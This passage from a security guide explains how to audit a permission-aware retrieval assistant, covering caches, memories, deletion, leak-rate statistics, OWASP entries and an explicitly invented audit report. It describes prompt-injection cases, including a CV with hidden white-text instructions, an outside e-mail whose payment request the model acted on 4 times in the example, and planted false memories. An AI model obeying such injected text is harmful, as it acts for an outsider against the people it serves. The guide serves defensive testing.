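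| Lookup key | Tenant, permission group and the question's embedding |
| Expiry | The end of the day |

A stored item's sources should include everything that was in the prompt that produced it, including earlier memories. Its permitted readers are the people who may read all of those sources. Information-flow labels use the same intersection. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) states the general rule that writing to a shared store may narrow the group of readers or leave it unchanged, but must never silently widen it. If a background task can't determine an item's owner or sources, it should keep the item private or not store it.

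The lookup key limits which entries the software compares. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers who store agent memories there to restrict each search to the permitted section both in the application's code and in the access rights of the account that runs it. If a programmer forgets the restriction in the code, the search then returns an error instead of another tenant's data.

Before using an item, the software should check the current permissions again. It may reuse item i for user u and question q only if

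sim(q, qᵢ) ≥ τ and P(u, d) = permit for every source d of item i

Checking ownership, as MemLeak's three measures do, isn't enough here. Suppose the assistant summarises a project folder for the contractor and saves the summary in the contractor's memory. If the company then withdraws the contractor's access to the folder, the contractor still owns the summary and would pass an ownership check. The condition above blocks the summary because the contractor is no longer allowed to read the folder.

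The condition also makes some sharing safe again. An answer based only on the staff handbook can go to every employee, which recovers many of the cache hits that separate caches would lose. The permission group in the key is still needed, because without it a director could receive an answer that the assistant wrote for the contractor from the handbook alone. The director is allowed to read that answer, but it leaves out the planned closure. Neither part of the rule detects a false answer that a colleague in the same group has planted.

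When the company deletes a source, it should also delete everything derived from it, or have the assistant rewrite that material from the remaining sources. Deletion destroys much less when summaries are small and draw on few sources. LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues, counts everything a model could see while writing a memory as a source. Lin and colleagues report that when the model summarised whole conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and a score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

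Planted memories need the same tracing. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the original planted entry from later memories that the agent has copied it into. An administrator who deletes only the original may leave working copies behind.

Deleting every recorded descendant can still leave the information recoverable from other text. In a separate paper also called *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) deleted facts about invented users and then tried to infer them from what remained. Direct questions recovered fewer than 1% of the facts from systems that actually deleted entries, but related texts about the same user revealed 18.3%. If the company deletes the board minutes, a remembered conversation about moving the Leeds furniture in March may still reveal the closure. Restoring an old backup of the memory can also bring back deleted entries and outdated permissions,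 so the company has to apply all later deletions and permission changes before anyone uses it.

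## Auditing a system and reading the results

The example company may have a permission filter, separate caches and a check on payments, but it doesn't yet know whether they work on its own documents. It can find out with six tests.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Place marker documents in each tenant and for each role | A marker's chunks have no permissions, or different ones from the source file | Indexing |
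| 2. Ask for every marker from every account | The retriever returns a marker to an account that may not read it | Permission filter, or the identity passed to it |
| 3. Compare the retrieved chunks with the answers | A forbidden marker appears in either of them | In the chunks: the filter or a later search step. Only in the answer: a cache, a memory or the conversation history |
| 4. Withdraw a permission and delete a document | The marker still comes back after the company's time limit | Index updates, copied permissions, old conversations |
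| 5. Use caches and memories from two accounts | A marker passes from one account to another that may not read it | Cache key, or the record of a memory's owner and sources |
| 6. Plant a request by someone with few permissions | An action that its author may not perform takes effect | The check on actions |

The order matters because a cached answer can reach the contractor without any search, which would hide a broken filter. The tester should therefore switch off caches and memories until the fifth test.

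The company also needs the supplier's written consent and, preferably, a copy of the system to test, with the same code and permissions. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training firm, warns that testing someone else's assistant without permission can be a crime in the US and Britain. For tests across tenants, the supplier can set up a second tenant that contains only invented documents.

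### Marker documents

A marker document is a short invented text containing a code that appears nowhere else. The directors' marker could be a memo about closing an office that doesn't exist. The code lets the tester identify the memo in a log with certainty, but retrieval depends on the sentences around it, because a random code has little meaning for an encoder to represent. If the software splits the memo into several chunks, each chunk needs its own code.

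Markers should enter the store by the same route as real documents. The tester then looks up each code in the database and compares the permissions stored there with those of the source file. If a marker is missing, nobody can retrieve it, and the later tests would show no leaks even if the access controls were broken.

### Asking from every account

The tester writes down who should receive what before sending any questions.

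| Account | Staff marker | Project marker | Directors' marker | Other tenant's marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | No | No | No |
| Contractor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other tenant's user | No | No | No | Yes |

The tester needs to check the "yes" cells as well as the "no" cells. If a question about the imaginary office doesn't retrieve the memo for a director, the contractor's failure to retrieve it is no evidence that the filter works. The tester should discard that question instead of counting it as a pass.

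The pattern of failures helps locate the fault. If every account receives the same chunks, the filter is probably using the identity of the assistant's service account. If only the other tenant's marker leaks, the fault is in tenant separation. If a director stops receiving permitted markers once the filter is on, the software may be filtering after the search and fetching too few candidates.

The tester should check every retrieved chunk, not only the markers, against the permissions in the original file store. Checking against the index's own labels would miss any errors in those labels.

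### Chunks that never reach the answer

If the contractor's question retrieves the directors' memo, the system has failed, even if the model answers from the staff handbook alone. As Arceo and Narsing assume, the model may leak anything it receives, and a differently worded question or a new model could reveal the memo's contents.

The log has to record the chunks when the software assembles the prompt, after any reranking or graph search. Logging earlier would miss chunks that a graph search adds, and would raise false alarms in a system that filters after the search, where forbidden candidates appear briefly by design.

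### Withdrawing access and deleting

The tester removes the contractor from the project role, immediately asks for the project marker, and repeats the question until the system no longer reveals it. In a separate run, the tester changes the folder's own list of readers, because the software may apply the two changes at different speeds. Each run should include a new conversation and one that was already open. If only the older conversation still reveals the marker, the index is up to date and the fault is in the conversation history.

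To test deletion, the tester also searches the database directly for the code. A partition or a backup may hold a copy that the assistant doesn't search now but could return after a restore.

The company has to set a time limit beforehand. Many companies would accept the delay of under three minutes that RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured in Copilot, but a delay until midnight is harder to defend.

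### Two accounts and one store of answers

With caches and memories turned back on, a director asks for the directors' marker. The contractor then asks the same question, first in the same words and then in different words. If the code appears in the contractor's answer but in none of the contractor's logged chunks, it came from a cache or memory. Repeating the test with only the cache on, and then with only the memory on, shows which one supplied it.

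The tester should also run the test in reverse. The contractor tells the assistant a harmless false fact containing a new code, and the director later asks about the subject. If the answer contains the code, an account with few permissions can write to the memory or cache that the assistant uses for the director. The tester should then repeat the fourth test, because an old answer can remain in the cache after a permission is withdrawn and the index has applied the change.

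### A stranger's request and a director's rights

For the sixth test, the tester replaces the payment tool with a stand-in that records requests without paying anyone. The tester then e-mails a payment request from an outside test address, and a director asks ordinary questions that retrieve the e-mail. The log should show separately whether the e-mail entered the prompt, whether the model requested the payment, and whether the software allowed it.

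If the model ignores the e-mail, the payment check hasn't been tested. The tester should also submit the payment request directly, with the e-mail recorded as its source, as though the model had complied. The check should refuse every time, even though the model's refusals vary with the wording. In another version of the test, the director requests a genuine payment and the e-mail supplies a false account number.

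The report should record whether a request failed only because the director declined to approve it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) reviews the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. It describes how text from a read-only source can trigger an action that changes something, and reports that human approval is often the only defence.

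### What a result of zero means

Suppose n independent questions produce no leaks. The 95% upper limit is the leak rate p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. Arceo and Narsing's 300 clean cross-tenant probes give an upper limit of about 1%, and their 90 clean injection probes give about 3.3%.

The same arithmetic gives the chance of catching a fault. If the true rate is 0.5%, 300 questions find at least one leak with probability

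1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

so the test would miss the fault more than one time in five.

| Independent questions | Upper limit if none leaks | Chance of finding a 0.5% leak rate | Chance of finding a 0.1% leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 36% | 9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 78% | 26% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 95% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The limit assumes that the questions are independent. If 300 questions are ten rewordings each of 30 originals, they may provide little more information than 30 independent questions, for which the limit is 9.5%. Pooling accounts can mislead in a similar way. If 300 questions cover six pairs of tenants equally, each pair gets 50, and the limit for any one pair is 5.8%.

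### An attacker doesn't sample

These limits describe an average over the kind of questions the tester drew, whereas an attacker looks for one question that works. Suppose a mislabelled board paper appears for one staff question in 10,000. A test of 300 random questions has a 3% chance of finding it, but a contractor who asks about its subject may get it on the first attempt. Telling the directors that fewer than 1% of questions leak would be accurate but of little use to them.

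Research on evaluation has mostly neglected attacks that aim at unknown future questions or explore a store whose contents the attacker doesn't know. Xu and colleagues distinguish these broader attacks from attacks on a known question or document. The broader attacks account for 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation papers centre on them.

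The company should therefore add searches that adapt to what they find, such as the extraction attacks, and run them from accounts with few permissions. Twenty clean runs would be some evidence that the system resists that attack program, but a better program might still succeed.

### Reading the code and the labels

A permission filter is ordinary code, so it should make the same decision every time for the same user, chunk and labels. A leak rate of 0.5% is therefore more likely to mean that some questions always lead to a chunk with a wrong label or to a search function without a filter than that the filter fails at random once in 200 searches. An auditor can find such faults by checking the labels and search functions directly.

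Labels are the easiest part to check completely. A program can compare the permissions on every chunk with those of its source file and list the errors, rather than estimate their rate. The access rule can also be tested case by case. Arceo and Narsing ran 48 cases through theirs and got the right decision in all of them. Treating these as a random sample would give an upper limit of 6% on the error rate, but it matters more whether the cases cover every branch of the rule, because repeating them would never expose a fault in a branch they left out.

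Arceo and Narsing's guarantee also depends on the login service assigning people to the right tenant and the database applying the filter it receives. A reviewer should check both, then list every function that can read the index and check that each one calls the filter. Their software checks permissions when a request arrives, when it selects a store, and when it reads the stored records. The reviewer can disable one of these checks at a time in a test copy to see whether the others still block unauthorized access.

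Some faults are in the software the assistant runs on. HackerDNA reports that OWASP's 2026 list cites access flaws in RAGFlow, a RAG program, and in Milvus, one of the databases Arceo and Narsing recommend. Both flaws have a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Testing the assistant with questions can't show whether an outsider could reach the database directly, so the audit should also check the database's version and settings. Auditors still need the sampled questions, because the code they review may be correct while the installed system runs an older version.

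### OWASP's entry and official guidance

OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, LLM08:2025, recommends permission-aware stores, strict partitions between groups, trusted data sources and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. The first three tests check the permissions and partitions, and all six depend on the logs. But the entry gives no test procedure or sample size, and it doesn't mention withdrawn permissions, deletion, caches or memories. It includes a useful case for the sixth test, a CV with instructions in white text on a white background, which indexing software reads but a person looking at the page can't see.

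The entry also covers reconstructing text from vectors, which none of the six tests measures. The company has to assess that risk by checking who can obtain the vectors and their backups.

In August 2026 the entry became LLM09:2026. Both HackerDNA and *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), by Respan, a firm that sells testing software, say it covers agent memories and semantic caches. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Invicti, another security vendor, lists its scope as unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 text. HackerDNA also mentions that result counts, similarity scores and response times give clues about hidden documents. The tester can record all three during the second test with little extra work.

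Cyber Security News summarises part of OWASP's new advice as a recommendation to check access before the software generates embeddings. Taken literally, that would be too early, because permissions can change after indexing. A system that checked access only at that point would fail the fourth test.

The new numbering can cause confusion in audit reports because "LLM08" now refers to hidden context exposure, so Respan advises recording the edition with every finding. It also advises reporting untested categories as untested, since readers may otherwise assume the system passed. The sixth test falls mostly under excessive agency, now LLM03:2026.

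David C's advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is to limit what a confused model can do, which is a reason to judge the sixth test by what takes effect rather than by whether the model refused. OWASP (2026) takes the same view in announcing the new edition of its list, though the list has no legal force. NIST's taxonomy helps to describe the accounts, since the contractor has query access and the outside sender has resource control. Neither David C's advice nor NIST's taxonomy sets an acceptable leakage rate for a RAG system. The company should accept no leakage of forbidden chunks, so one confirmed case is enough to fail.

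### An invented audit report

All the findings and figures in this example are invented.

System: a copy of the company's assistant with 40,000 chunks and the live permission settings.

Accounts: an employee, a contractor, a director, a user in a second test tenant, and an outside e-mail sender.

Reference: LLM09:2026 and LLM03:2026.

| Test | Result | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on markers | 16 of 16 correct | Pass | None |
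| Labels on the whole store | 12 chunks of old board papers open to all staff | Fail: indexing | Correct the labels and retire the old import script |
| Questions from every account | 600 sent, 576 valid, no forbidden chunks | No leak found. Upper limit 0.5% for questions of this kind | Repeat after every update |
| Questions about the 12 mislabelled chunks | 9 of 20 gave the employee a forbidden chunk | Fail: indexing | Repeat once the labels are correct |
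| Withdrawn permission | Removal from a role worked at the next question. A change to a folder's readers took 9 hours, against a limit of 15 minutes | Fail: index updates | Check this folder's permissions in the file store at each search |
| Deleted document | Gone from search and the database after 3 minutes | Pass | None |
| Shared cache | 11 of 40 answers to the contractor contained the directors' marker, with no matching chunk in the log | Fail: cache key | Keep the cache off until its key includes the permission group |
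| Shared memory | No leaks in 40 attempts. Upper limit 7% | Inconclusive | Review the code and run 300 more |
| Payment request from outside | 50 questions retrieved the e-mail 31 times. The model requested payment 4 times, and the stand-in tool accepted all 4 | Fail: the tool checks only the director's rights | Block payments in sessions that contain outside text |
| Response times and backups | No result | Not tested | Test before the next release |

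The 576 clean questions did not reveal the wrong labels because none of them concerned the old board papers. The tester found the errors by comparing labels and then wrote 20 questions to confirm that an ordinary employee could exploit them.

The decision is to let employees use the assistant for document questions once the 12 labels are correct and the folder check is in place. Payments, the shared cache and the shared memory stay off until each passes a new test.
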